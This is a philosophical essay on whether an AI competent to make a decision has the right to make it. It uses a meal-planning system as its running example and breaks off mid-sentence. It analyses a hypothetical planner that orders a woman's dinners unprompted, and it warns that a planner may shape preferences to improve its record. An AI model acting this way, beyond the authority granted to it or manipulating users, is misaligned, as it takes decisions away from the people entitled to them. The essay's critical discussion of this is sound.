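# Competence versus appropriateness: when a machine fit to make a decision should not be allowed to make it

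## Being able to decide and having the right to decide

Two standards for judging who or what should make a decision are competence, which is how well the decider decides, and appropriateness, which is whether the decision is that decider's to make. People have always applied both to one another. A mother may see more clearly than her grown son whom he ought to marry, but she has no right to decide for him. In the 1970s, computer scientists and philosophers began to argue about whether there are decisions no computer should make, however good it becomes at making them. The question has more practical weight today because AI systems now make many decisions as well as people do or better, so fewer cases can be settled by objecting that the machine would get it wrong.

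Suppose a woman lives alone and cooks for herself. A planning program has years of her shopping records, her comments on past meals, her medical results and her monthly budget. One week, without being asked, it starts choosing her dinners, ordering the ingredients and putting the recipes on her kitchen screen. She enjoys these dinners more than the ones she used to pick, and they suit her health and fit her budget. Most people would still feel that the planner had overstepped, though it is harder to say what it did wrong.

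The usual complaints about machines don't apply, since the case rules out bad food, bad health and overspending. If she had told the planner on Sunday to take care of the week's dinners, most of the complaint would disappear, though the food and the bill would be the same. The complaint is therefore about the missing permission. Even if she would have agreed, predicting her agreement is different from getting it, and the planner could have got it with a single message. Some people would be delighted to come home to a dinner they never had to think about, which is a good reason to go on next week but doesn't mean the planner had permission this week.

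### Two standards and four combinations

From here on, competence means the ability, shown by evidence, to make a given kind of decision at a given standard. A planner that is good at dinners may be bad at choosing a doctor. Its dinners may do well by the standard of enjoyment, health and cost, but badly by another standard she cares about, such as keeping her grandmother's recipes in use. An untested planner may be excellent, but nobody is entitled to call it competent until there is evidence.

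Appropriateness is whether it is right for this decider to make this decision, however well it would make it. Often that depends on who has the authority to decide, meaning whose decision counts. A patient has this authority over her own treatment, a court over a sentence, and the woman over her dinner. She can also delegate a decision, which means letting another make it while she keeps the authority to take it back. If she could never take it back, she would have surrendered the decision. If she tells the planner on Sunday to handle the week and cancels on Wednesday, the decision about Wednesday's dinner is hers again.

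Authority and appropriateness usually coincide, but they are not the same. A son has the authority to decide what goes into his father's eulogy, but many people would think it wrong of him to leave that to a program, even a very eloquent one.

Since competence and appropriateness can each be present or absent, there are four combinations.

| | Appropriate | Not appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| **Competent** | A mechanic picks new tyres for a car whose owner asked her to | A professional gardener replants a neighbour's flower beds, beautifully, while the neighbour is on holiday |
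| **Not competent** | A man with no eye for colour chooses the paint for his own bedroom and regrets it, as he did last time | A house guest who knows nothing about medicine changes the dose of the host's tablets |

Arguments about machines can easily forget the man with the paint, who decides badly but has every right to decide. His friends may tell him so and offer advice, but they may not repaint the room without his consent. The dinner planner that acts unprompted is like the gardener, able to decide but without the right to. The woman's instruction on Sunday gives it that right without changing its skill, so it is then like the mechanic, who has both.

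Authority does sometimes require evidence of competence. People must pass a test to get a driving licence, for example, but passing it doesn't give them the right to drive a neighbour's car without permission.

### Ability and power

A sceptic may say that the planner decides nothing, because people built it and run it, and the program only computes. The philosopher James Moor addressed this objection in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) by separating two senses of making a decision. In the narrow sense, making a decision is just arriving at one, as when someone picks a card for a conjuror. In the broad sense, it includes investigating the possible courses of action, evaluating them, and selecting one on that basis. A tossed coin can make decisions only in the narrow sense, and the sceptic claims that the same is true of computers.

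Moor answered with the example of A. L. Samuel's checkers program. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it might reach with a formula whose terms stood for features of the board. By playing many games, some against itself, it learned which features mattered and adjusted their weights. It began as a poor player and went on to beat a champion. This is deciding in the broad sense. Using a formula does not disqualify the program, since a human player could use the same one, only far more slowly. A lack of consciousness does not disqualify it either. Moor pointed out that people often decide what to eat or wear without any awareness of why.

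On this account the dinner planner makes decisions in the full sense, because it surveys recipes, weighs them against its records about the woman, and selects. The distinction between the two senses also shows that a person can hand over only part of a decision. If the planner offers her three dinners with reasons, it has done most of the investigating and evaluating but left the selection to her.

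Moor distinguished the ability to make decisions from the power to make them, which requires being in the appropriate situation and having the authority. He thought the sceptic confused the two in saying that humans make the decisions and merely use computers to do it. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. The voters use the president to make decisions, but the president is still a decision maker. People can delegate decisions to a computer in the same way, and when they do, he argued, they delegate control.

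Moor's "power" has two parts, being in a situation to decide and having the authority to decide, and the dinner case shows that a machine can have the first without the second. A planner connected to the woman's grocery account and payment card is already in a situation to decide what she eats, but it has no authority to do so. A president gets both from the office. Software often gets access first, for a convenience like reordering coffee, and the question of authority comes up late or never. Anyone judging a hand-over should therefore ask what the machine is in a position to do as well as what someone has authorized it to do.

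When people hand a decision to a computer, they remain responsible for the decision to hand it over. Moor held that the computers he was discussing could be causally responsible for their decisions without being legally or morally responsible, and he noted that one cannot sue a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* concludes that those who oversee a computer must accept responsibility for the choice to use it, and might exercise that responsibility by revoking the choice. This is why delegation, as defined above, includes the standing to take the decision back.

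### Weizenbaum's objection and Moor's reply

Moor was writing partly against Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1966 Weizenbaum created ELIZA, a program that imitated some of a therapist's conversation, and he was disturbed that users thought it was intelligent. Ten years later he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In its best-known passage, quoted in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), he wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and in some cases may even reach correct ones. But he argued that they will do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept", and that people ought not to give them such tasks.

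Weizenbaum saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He quoted his book saying so in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), after McCarthy, a leading artificial intelligence researcher at Stanford, wrote a draft review that misread his argument as a forecast that machines would stay stupid. He argued instead that a computer acquires its knowledge through a different experience of the world from a human being's, and so its intelligence must always remain alien over a certain range of human affairs.

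Moor replied that this confuses lack of information with lack of competence. An outsider may start out ignorant of a culture but could, in principle, decide well once informed. A visiting physician may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community she visits. Similarly, a computer that will never have a bacterial infection may still be very good at deciding how to treat one. Moor also found the word "bases" unclear. It might mean the computer's internal workings or the justifications it could offer, and Weizenbaum had not shown that either must always be unacceptable.

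McCarthy made a similar objection. *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (McCarthy, 1976) gives the counter-example of people who can neither see nor hear, yet develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. This comparison is weaker than Moor's reply, because such people still have human bodies and families. Moor's reply doesn't depend on the machine seeing the world as people do, only on its making good decisions, and whether it does is an empirical question.

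Moor had the stronger argument on competence. An alien intelligence can still decide well, as the planner that has never tasted food does when it picks dinners the woman enjoys. But the passage from Weizenbaum's book continues after Moor stops quoting it. In the lines that Berry includes, Weizenbaum says that the relevant issues are ethical, and that the limits on applying computers are "ultimately statable only in terms of oughts". Proof that the machine decides well doesn't refute this claim because, as Weizenbaum correctly saw, someone can accept that a decision is correct and still object to who or what made it.

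Weizenbaum then weakened his own case. In the next sentence he argued that since nobody now has a way of making computers wise, nobody ought now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. This argument about ability stops applying to a task once a machine shows the wisdom it requires, whereas an argument about who has the right to decide would still apply. Because Weizenbaum did not separate the two arguments, a reader who finds the one about ability out of date can easily reject the one about rights too.

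Weizenbaum's vocabulary causes a related confusion. According to Just Tech's summary of his book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he used "deciding" for computation and "choosing" for human judgment, which can take in emotions and compare unlike things without reducing them to numbers. If choosing is human by definition, then no machine chooses, but the woman can't learn from that definition whether the planner's dinners are worse than hers or whether it may order them.

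Moor conceded that people may sometimes be right to keep a decision out of an outsider's hands, but he gave no reasons for doing so. His own example can be extended to show that there must be some. The visiting physician may understand a villager's illness better than the villager does, but the villager still accepts or refuses the treatment. More information would make the physician a better doctor, but the decision would still belong to the villager.

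Weizenbaum did give a reason for opposing psychotherapy by machine, even if it "cured" people. He feared that patients treated by a computer would come to regard themselves as mere objects, and he compared the treatment with lobotomy, which also "cures" certain disorders while harming the patient. McCarthy's reply shows how hard it is to separate this kind of objection from a complaint about results. He preferred to say that lobotomy doesn't cure anyone, because it destroys essential parts of the personality. On that view, the damage is a bad result, and a therapist who causes it is not competent. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) instead questions Weizenbaum's moral premise that treating people as less than whole persons dehumanises them. It points out that a fair election rightly treats voters as anonymous. So even if computers never fully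 understand human problems, it remains an open question when using them wrongs a person.

McCarthy's move suggests a practical way to sort objections. We first add every bad effect anyone can name to the standard the machine has to meet. If the planner makes the woman forget how to cook, or leaves her feeling managed, that counts against its dinners. We then suppose the machine meets this larger standard and check whether any objection is left. In the dinner case, the remaining objection is that it is her dinner and she did not hand over the decision. People can reasonably disagree about how much weight this deserves, and someone who cares only about results will say none, but testing the planner further will not settle the disagreement.

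### The order of the questions

Moor ended with two questions for anyone considering a computer as decision maker. The first is how competent the computer is and how anyone has demonstrated that competence. The second is why, given our basic goals and values, it is better to use a computer here than a person. Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, had already complained that where a simple man asks "is it good?", the question in technology is "will it work?", and that whoever dictates the questions largely determines the answers. His complaint gives a reason to distrust the order of Moor's questions, because people who begin with performance may never consider anything else.

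Despite this danger, competence is still the sensible place to begin in most cases, because a bad result there usually settles the matter with little effort. If the planner picks dinners the woman dislikes, nobody has to work out how much her right to choose matters. But if someone plainly has no standing to make the proposal, such as an employer who wants to plan the staff's evening meals, it can be rejected without any testing. Moor's second question, which decider better serves "our" goals, also needs to be split up, because it leaves out who has the right to decide.

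Before asking whether a machine should be allowed to make a decision, it helps to state exactly what the machine would decide. Moor imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when someone else had decided on the layoff and the computer had only worked out which fifth of the employees had the least seniority.

1. Does the machine decide well, for this kind of decision and by a standard that takes in everything the person cares about? The dinner planner does.
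2. Whose decision is it, and has that person handed it over? Here the unprompted planner fails. The woman can put that right with one instruction, so the remaining questions are worth her time before she gives it.
3. What is it worth to her to choose for herself, apart from getting a good dinner?
4. Whom else does the decision affect? A dinner for one is about as private as decisions get. A family table is less so, and a judge's sentence or a doctor's treatment falls on someone other than the decider.
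5. If the machine would do better and the person still has a claim to decide, which should give way?
6. How much of the decision should she hand over, and how would she notice that it was time to take it back?

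## Testing whether the machine decides well

Moor's first question is what a computer is competent at and how anyone has shown it. To answer it, we need evidence about the exact decision the computer makes. The computer in his layoff example may have sorted the employees perfectly, but that would not show that the firm should have dismissed anyone.

A company may advertise a dinner planner as deciding what is healthy for each customer, although nutritionists chose the targets and the program only looks for recipes that meet them. Even if the program is very good at finding recipes, its record would not show that the targets suit a particular customer.

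### Records and reasons

Moor judged how well a decision maker performs by two kinds of evidence, its record of decisions and the justifications it gives for them. Which matters more depends on whether people can readily mark the decisions right or wrong. Moor called the standards clear when they can and fuzzy when they can't. Betting on horses has clear standards because the horse either wins or doesn't, so a bettor who keeps picking winners doesn't need to explain his method. Choosing a career and grading essays have fuzzy standards. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were correct, but a colleague can read the reasons for each grade and judge whether they are sound. Many decisions fall between these two kinds. Even under clear standards, justifications matter when there is no record or people have reason to distrust it.

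Planning dinner mixes the two. Whether a recipe contains peanuts, or the week's shopping costs more than £60, has a clear answer, so a long record without mistakes is good evidence that the planner gets it right, and its reasons add little. Whether the woman enjoyed a dish is less clear, though she can give it a score. It is a fuzzy question whether she is eating as she should, given that she cares about her health, her grandmother's recipes and not spending every evening at the stove, so she would want to see the planner's reasons.

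Moor's example of a computer deciding under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. Physicians often had to start treatment before a laboratory could identify the bacterium, and experts disagreed about some of the right choices. MYCIN held more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion. It could also explain how it had reached its advice, so a physician could check a recommendation without knowing the program's overall record. In an early evaluation, experts found its therapy recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the same experts would have accepted one another's recommendations. If that rate was also 75%, MYCIN was as good as a colleague by this measure.

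MYCIN's explanations came from the rules that had produced its advice. A language model today can write a fluent justification for almost any dinner, but the justification may not reflect how it made the choice. The woman can still check its claims, such as how much salt the soup contains or whether she has complained about aubergines before. Moor thought inspecting the program itself was useful but not essential, since we often judge other people competent from their performance alone. He warned, though, that a program that performs well in general may contain hidden bugs.

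### What tests of meal planners have measured

A single system can be competent at one goal and incompetent at another. Tac, Gardner and Kuhl (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers*, trained a model on 2,216 human-written burger recipes and used it to generate a million new ones. They selected recipes for taste, low environmental impact or nutrition, and compared them with the Big Mac in a blind tasting with 101 people at a restaurant. One of the burgers selected for taste scored 5.7 for overall liking, against 5.3 for the Big Mac. The bean burger selected for nutrition scored 63 on an index of healthy eating, against 34 for the Big Mac, but only 3.8 for liking.

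So whether the model is good at burgers depends on what the burgers are for. The scores are also averages, which show how much a group liked a recipe, but a planner that cooks for one person needs to please that person. Individual ratings for the bean burger varied a good deal, so some tasters may have liked it very much.

In *ShanLiangRen*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that plans a whole day's food for a particular person, which is closer to what the woman's planner does. The system first turns the user's details and requests into firm constraints, such as allergies and the number of dishes per meal, and a target range for each nutrient. It discards every recipe that breaks a constraint. A language model, GPT-5.4, then drafts plans from the remaining recipes. A separate calculation adds up the nutrients, and the model revises the plan wherever a nutrient falls outside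 its range.

The researchers compared ShanLiangRen with language models working alone on 300 planning cases, and had a nutrition PhD check the plans against food composition tables. ShanLiangRen satisfied all of the personal constraints and hit 78.9% of the nutrient targets, compared with 87.5% and 60.4% for GPT-5.4 alone. The constraints include allergies, so the difference between 87.5% and 100% matters a lot. The test shows that a well-built system can write plans that fit a specification. Nobody ate the food as part of the test, and the specification came largely from Chinese dietary guidelines, so the result is no evidence about whether those guidelines are right for a given user.

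Adults with prediabetes or type 2 diabetes did use the planner in a pilot trial, *Effect of a Personalized Mobile App on Glucose Control*. According to the paper, the app's plans came close to their nutritional targets. For example, they supplied an average of 36 grams of fibre a day, when the target was 30 to 45. But users gave the lunches and dinners an average of three stars out of five. That sounds mediocre, though we would need to know how the same people would have rated the lunches they normally made.

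The evidence on health is more favourable. *Artificial Intelligence Applications to Personalized Dietary Recommendations*, a systematic review, found nine studies that compared AI-generated diets with alternatives. In six of them, the AI diets led to significantly better clinical outcomes. The alternatives included Mediterranean diets and plans by dietitians, which are demanding comparisons. If the woman's goal is to control her blood sugar, this is evidence for letting a planner help.

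A trial of a diet chatbot shows why tests need to measure what people eat as well as how good the text is. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, added two language-model features to the chatbot, one that reworded its messages and one that offered counselling. The features did well in tests of the text, where people preferred about 65% of the reworded messages to the originals. Yet in a seven-week randomised trial with 81 people, they had no consistent effect on what participants ate. The trial ran in 2024 with a small model, so it tells us little about how well today's systems could do. But people don't always follow good advice, even from a better adviser.

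For the woman, the comparison that matters is between the planner's choice and the one she would make herself on an ordinary Thursday, when she is tired and has half a cabbage in the fridge, rather than a Big Mac or a dietitian's plan. She won't choose as carefully then as she would on a free Sunday, so the planner has less to beat. But she can take her tiredness into account, while the planner may not have that information.

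She could run the comparison herself by tossing a coin every Sunday for ten weeks to settle who plans the coming week's dinners, scoring each dinner the evening she eats it, and keeping the receipts. Over only ten weeks, a small difference in the scores would mean little, but a large one would be better evidence about her own case than any average. She should also write down in advance what would count as a good result. Otherwise a planner that does well on cost and badly on pleasure could be judged good because someone looked only at the cost.

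### Predicting what one person will like

Pleasure is the part of the test where we might expect the person to have the advantage. The best recent comparison is Chen, Zheng and Zhu's *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), which used data from MovieLens, a film-rating site that asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, involving 277 members, the member later rated the film. The researchers compared each guess with the site's own prediction and with those of three stronger recommenders, which they trained on up to 33 million ratings.

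Members predicted their own ratings better than the site or the trained recommenders did. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement in pattern and 0 none. The correlation was 0.34 for the site's predictions and between 0.54 and 0.59 for the trained recommenders. To test whether members had simply stuck to their guesses, the researchers looked at films that members had rated years earlier and then reported as unseen. Guesses about these films still had a correlation of 0.67 with the old ratings, which the guesses can't have influenced.

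To explain the result, Chen and colleagues split a rating into four parts:

rating = general appeal of the film + how generously this member rates + match between member and film + noise of the occasion

A recommender can estimate very precisely how appealing a film is in general if many people have rated it, and how generously a member rates if she has a long history. It can only infer how well the film suits her, and she may know relevant things that no rating records, such as that the trailer didn't interest her. The noise in her rating comes from things like her mood and company, which no forecast can capture.

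The equation also shows that predicting a score and making a choice are different tasks. When the woman chooses between two dinners, her generosity as a rater is the same for both and drops out, so only their order matters. The gap between people and machines was smaller on this task. When members later gave two films different ratings, their earlier guesses had ranked the pair correctly in 72% of cases. The trained recommenders did so in 64% to 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. The site's own recommender was correct in 56% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On old films with many ratings, the machines did at least as well as the members.

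The study tested film recommenders that worked mainly from ratings, so its results may not fully apply to a meal planner. A planner that has read years of the woman's comments has more to go on, and she can also tell it that she is tired. Still, when the researchers added the member's guess to everything the machines had, the squared error of the prediction fell by 26%. This shows that a person can hold information that a very large record lacks, and that asking for it helps, though not that people will always predict their own taste better. A good planner would therefore ask her now and then what she feels like eating.

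Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested whether a language model does better when it has a lot of information about someone. They used "digital twins", language models given a real person's data and asked to answer as that person would. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies, on subjects from politics to luxury goods, the researchers put the same questions to the people and their twins. To score accuracy, they divided the average gap between the two answers by the range of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is 1, the range is 6, and the accuracy is 0.83.

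The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.746 for a model given only facts such as age, sex, income and education. By this measure, hundreds of personal answers added almost nothing. They did help a little in telling people apart. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, against 0.145 with the demographic facts alone. Newer models may well do better, and anyone can check by running the same comparison.

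Good results need a baseline too. In *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), digital twins built from people's Reddit posts predicted consumer preferences with about 88% accuracy. To know how much the twins had learned about individuals, we would need the score of a model that guessed what people in general prefer. *One stout to rule them all* (2026) asked language models which beers particular tasters would like best. None of the models matched tasters to their favourites well, and some just suggested popular craft styles. But the larger models did much better than the smaller ones, which is a reason to test current models before assuming that they would fail.

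A planner may choose every dinner well and still plan a poor week. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent choose between pairs of Facebook pages on behalf of 1,000 users. Each user already followed both pages in every pair, so each choice was something the user liked. Yet when the agent had a description of the user, its picks covered a narrower range of topics than random picks from the same pairs, by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. The agent ran on an older model, but the problem doesn't depend on weak ability. If a planner always serves the dish the woman is most likely to enjoy, she may get mushroom risotto every week, so she should score the whole week as well as each dinner.

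A planner can also improve its record by changing people's preferences to fit its predictions instead of predicting them better, a warning that Villiger (2026) repeats from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, so if the planner keeps serving lentils and her scores for them rise, it may have understood her taste or changed it. She might not mind, but she shouldn't treat the rise as proof that the planner knew her taste all along. An occasional dinner from her old repertoire would help her tell whether her taste had changed.

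### When neither dish is better

All these tests assume that there is a right answer, and sometimes there may not be one. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang describes a hard choice as one between options that we can compare, although neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Typically each is better in some respects, and their overall value is similar. Her examples include whether to be a physician or an architect, but a hard choice can also be minor, like the choice between lasagne and risotto in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Hard Choices, Fredkin's Paradox and is Ethics a Waste of Time?*

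In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) uses apple pie and lemon sorbet to set out an argument for the odd-seeming claim that one dish can be neither better than, worse than nor equal to another. The argument works just as well with the lasagne and the risotto.

1. The woman has tasted both dishes, and neither seems tastier to her overall.
2. The kitchen offers the lasagne with a slightly better cheese. She likes this lasagne more than the ordinary one.
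3. She still doesn't find the improved lasagne tastier than the risotto.
4. If the ordinary lasagne and the risotto had been equally tasty, any improvement to the lasagne would have put it ahead. It didn't, so they weren't equal.

No single score for each dish can reproduce the woman's judgements. If the lasagne and the risotto both score 8 and the better cheese raises the lasagne to 8.1, then the lasagne ranks above the risotto.

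Philosophers disagree about whether this proves that parity exists. Villiger lists three other explanations of hard choices. The woman may be ignorant of something relevant, "tastier" may be too vague to rank the two dishes, or the dishes may not be comparable. Goodman replies to the first explanation that she has tried both dishes and is the authority on how they taste to her. But she could know exactly how they taste and still be unable to detect a very small difference in how much she likes them, which would produce the same pattern with the cheese. The argument is stronger for careers than for dinners, because a person who is torn between medicine and philosophy usually stays torn even if one of them would pay an extra £500 a year, a difference she can easily detect.

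If the options are on a par, the reasons she has found don't settle the choice. In Chang's account, which Villiger and Goodman both summarise, she can then drift, taking one option without putting herself behind it, or commit, creating a new reason by standing for something the option offers. For example, she might order the risotto because she wants to be someone who takes trouble over a slow dish. This way of talking sounds more natural for a choice like becoming a doctor than for a choice of dinner.

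Goodman argues that machines can't do this. Machine learning needs an objective function, a formula that reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number. Any two numbers are equal or one is larger, so the formula can't represent parity. A machine also can't detect parity by watching what people choose. If the woman picks the risotto, the machine can't conclude that she thinks it at least as good as the lasagne, because she may have found them on a par and committed to one. Even a perfect record of her past behaviour wouldn't show which explanation is true. Goodman concludes that AI cannot and should not resolve hard choices.

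The "cannot" is too strong. The number that a model learns to raise in training measures how well it does its job, and that job can include reporting that two dishes are on a par, just as a student working for marks can get full marks for writing "there is no best answer here". Systems can also keep several scores separate. ShanLiangRen keeps plans that no other plan matches or beats on every nutrient, and offers the user alternatives with different trade-offs. One of those plans may still be clearly better overall, so this isn't yet a way of recognising parity, but it shows that a planner needn't reduce everything to a single ranking before it responds to the user.

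Chang responds to Goodman by proposing that engineers build machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a human when one arises. Villiger suggests some signs such a machine could look for: the options offer different kinds of value, neither is better on all the relevant dimensions, and the person's past behaviour fits several explanations equally well. Nobody yet knows how reliably a machine could identify real hard choices this way, but engineers can work on the problem and test their solutions.

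### Choices that change the chooser

Better prediction seems most useful where people know least about what awaits them. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences are transformative. A person can't know what being a parent is like until she becomes one, so she can't judge beforehand how good it would be for her. The experience may also change what she values. If she loves going out now, she may come to prefer evenings at home with a baby, and the theory of rational choice doesn't settle whether her present or future preferences should count for more.

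Suppose an AI system predicts how parenthood would turn out for a woman who has never had children, using her messages, her diary and the experience of thousands of parents. Villiger sees a dilemma. A prediction based on how parenthood went for others relies on their values, while one based on her own past choices relies on values that are hers but don't concern parenthood. For example, data on how much she watches baby videos are useless without a generalisation linking such videos to happiness as a parent, which has to come from other people.

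Another difficulty is that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, gives each outcome a number on a scale with no natural zero or unit. She would learn nothing from hearing that other parents got 8 units of value from having children unless she could match their scale to hers at two points. Ratings in words, such as "liked" or "extremely liked", are easier to use but less exact.

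Villiger then grants that the machine could predict all of this accurately, but argues that the choice would still be open. Suppose the woman is considering a smaller change than parenthood, such as giving up meat for good, which would slowly change what she enjoys and cares about. A perfect predictor tells her how she would rate each future by her present values and by the values she would come to have. The numbers are invented, and using them assumes that one scale can serve for both sets of values.

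| | By her present values | By her later values |
|---|---|---|
| Give up meat | 4 | 9 |
| Keep eating meat | 6 | 5 |

Let *w* be the weight she gives her present values, and 1 − *w* the weight she gives her later ones. Giving up meat is then worth 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*), and keeping it is worth 6*w* + 5(1 − *w*). The two are equal when *w* is two-thirds. She should keep eating meat if *w* is higher than that, and stop if it is lower. The predictor supplied every number in the table, but it can't predict *w*, because how much her present values ought to count isn't a fact about the future.

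The best reply is that prediction can settle more of these choices than Villiger allows. If keeping meat had scored 3 by her present values, giving it up would be better in both columns and the weight wouldn't matter. Good predictions could show that many choices that look transformative have this easy form. It also isn't obviously a fault that a prediction draws on other people. People rely on strangers when trying a new restaurant. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people predicted their enjoyment of an event better from another person's reaction than from information about the event itself. If such predictions had a good record for parenthood among people like her, it would be strange to ignore them because the evidence came from others.

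This reply works against the claim that prediction is no use in transformative choices, but not where the columns conflict. Villiger is right that in those cases the choice has to rest on something other than prediction. The woman choosing alone has the same problem, though, because she can't look up the correct weight either.

### Whose shortcoming is it?

Competence is relative to a standard. If a hard or transformative choice has no best answer, no standard can require the machine to find one, so not finding one doesn't show a limit on its competence. Nor can anyone show that the machine chose better than the woman would have. If the lasagne and the risotto really are on a par, a long record of choosing the lasagne is evidence of neither skill nor error.

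A competent planner would still rule out the dishes that are clearly worse, identify when two of the remaining dishes are on a par, and report that they are. A planner that instead ranks the lasagne first by 0.1 points has made a mistake, even if the lasagne is delicious, because it presents the woman's choice as settled when it was open. Better engineering could correct this mistake, and tests could show whether it had.

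Suppose engineers do correct it. The planner reports truthfully that the dishes are on a par, and then orders the lasagne without asking. If we still object, it must be because the choice was hers to make, since neither dish was worse. That objection is about appropriateness. Kozlovski (2023) raises the same kind of objection in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* He accepts that an algorithm that tells us what to do in hard choices would be easy to write, but says that by following it we would give up the power to shape who we are. Goodman's "should not" rests on a similar thought, and it still stands even if his "cannot" is wrong.

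The strength of this reason depends on how much choosing matters to the person, and Kozlovski's argument seems too sweeping when applied to dinner. He holds that a choice is unsuitable for delegation because of its structure, whatever the stakes. Chang thinks that the relation between two options on a par never permits us to settle the choice by tossing a coin, but allows that there can be outside reasons for doing so, such as saving time. The woman has such a reason on a busy Thursday, so she may tell the planner to pick whenever two dishes are on a par, though saving ten minutes would be a poor reason to let it pick her career.

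## Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

Suppose the woman runs her ten-week trial and the planner wins easily. Her scores are higher in its weeks, her blood tests have improved and the receipts are smaller. A short argument may now tempt her:

1. The planner knows better than I do what I should eat.
2. So the planner should decide what I eat.

This argument gives her a good reason to let the planner choose, since she would probably eat better if she did. But it doesn't justify the planner in ordering unprompted. That would require the stronger conclusion that the planner has the right to decide even without her permission, and the argument supports this only with a further premise, that whoever knows better what someone should do has the right to decide what she does.

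Few people would accept that premise if they saw it written down. It would let a clever investor move a stranger's savings. The right to decide would also keep passing to whoever knew more, so the woman would lose it whenever a dietitian came to stay, and the planner would lose it when a rival company released a better planner.

### The expert/boss fallacy

The political philosopher David Estlund, writing about government in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), called this kind of reasoning the expert/boss fallacy. He accepts that some people know better than others which laws are best, but denies that this gives them authority over anyone. In an exchange on Cato Unbound, an online magazine, he asked such experts, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If knowing best were enough, we could find out whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether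 they were correct. The argument is no better for economists. In *On Bosses*, also on Cato Unbound, he added that some people can be legitimate bosses, but that "because I know best" isn't what makes them so.

Estlund argues that even a doctor's right to make decisions and perform procedures on us comes mainly from our consent. The doctor's expertise explains why a sensible patient consents. In the same way, the planner's record is a good reason for the woman to agree, but the planner may order her dinners only because she has agreed.

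Consent can't justify authority in politics, because most people have never consented to their government. Estlund therefore requires that a justification for ruling be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. These include many mistaken views but exclude, for example, the view that one race has a right to rule the others. Rule by experts fails this test because reasonable people can doubt that the experts are experts, even when they are. Democracy passes it, he thinks, because people with any qualified point of view can accept that democracy has some tendency to produce good decisions. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must respect the verdict even if it is mistaken, but would have little reason to if juries decided at random.

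The requirement that everyone reasonable accept the claim does little to protect the woman's choice of dinner. After ten weeks of scores, nobody need doubt that the planner chooses better, and she may say so herself, but that doesn't give it authority over her. *Identity Threat*, a discussion of paternalism, describes a similar case, in which Ursula may admit that Tina is better equipped to choose where Ursula should study without admitting that Tina is entitled to guide her choices. Dinner for one is a self-regarding decision, meaning its effects fall mainly on the person who makes it. For decisions like this, Estlund's point about consent matters more than his test for governments.

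Estlund does allow authority without actual consent in one kind of case, when refusing consent would be morally wrong. He argues that the authority can then bind a person as if she had consented. Someone who rejected a fair and reasonably accurate jury system might be bound this way. But the woman does nothing wrong by continuing to plan her own dinners, so this argument doesn't give the planner authority over her.

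Estlund's critics mostly dispute what he says about voters. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, the economist Bryan Caplan replied that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected Estlund of circular reasoning, letting popularity determine which views are reasonable and then using reasonable agreement to defend popular rule. Estlund owes an account of how wrong a majority can be before it loses its claim to rule. But Caplan is comparing two groups who want to rule other people. The woman's claim to choose her own dinner doesn't depend on outnumbering anyone, so it survives even if Caplan is right about majorities. Caplan wanted to rely less on democracy and more on private choice.

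The political philosopher Jason Brennan, who argues for restricting the vote, agrees that expertise alone entitles nobody to power over others. In a passage that Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan says that a nutritionist may not compel him to follow a diet, even if she knows it would be good for him. He argues instead that people have a claim not to be subjected to incompetent decisions, so ignorance can be a reason to deny someone authority over others.

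This principle applies to machines, so anyone who wants a planner to make decisions for other people should first have to show that it is competent. But the principle doesn't take away the woman's right to choose her own dinner, because nobody else has to eat it. Her choices also affect her at seventy, but treating her later self as another person would leave her with hardly any decisions of her own, since even skipping the dentist affects that later self. And showing that she was unfit to decide still wouldn't show that the planner had acquired the right to decide for her.

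### When it makes sense to follow an expert

Daniel Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, thinks we can reject rule by experts without Estlund's test. He notes that critics doubt whether anyone can draw a principled line between qualified and unqualified views. He asks instead why expertise would ever give other people a duty to obey. One reason is that obeying an expert can make up for one's own poor judgement. This is a better reason than respect, which we can show experts by listening carefully or giving them trophies. Suppose a passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor who can't perform the resuscitation himself tells another passenger how to do it. The second passenger has a duty to help but doesn't know how, so he ought to do what the doctor says.

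But following experts helps only people who can tell who the experts are. Suppose the woman picks a suitable dinner 60% of the time. A good planner would do so 80% of the time and a bad one 20%, and she has to choose between the two. If *p* is her chance of choosing the good one, her chance of a suitable dinner is

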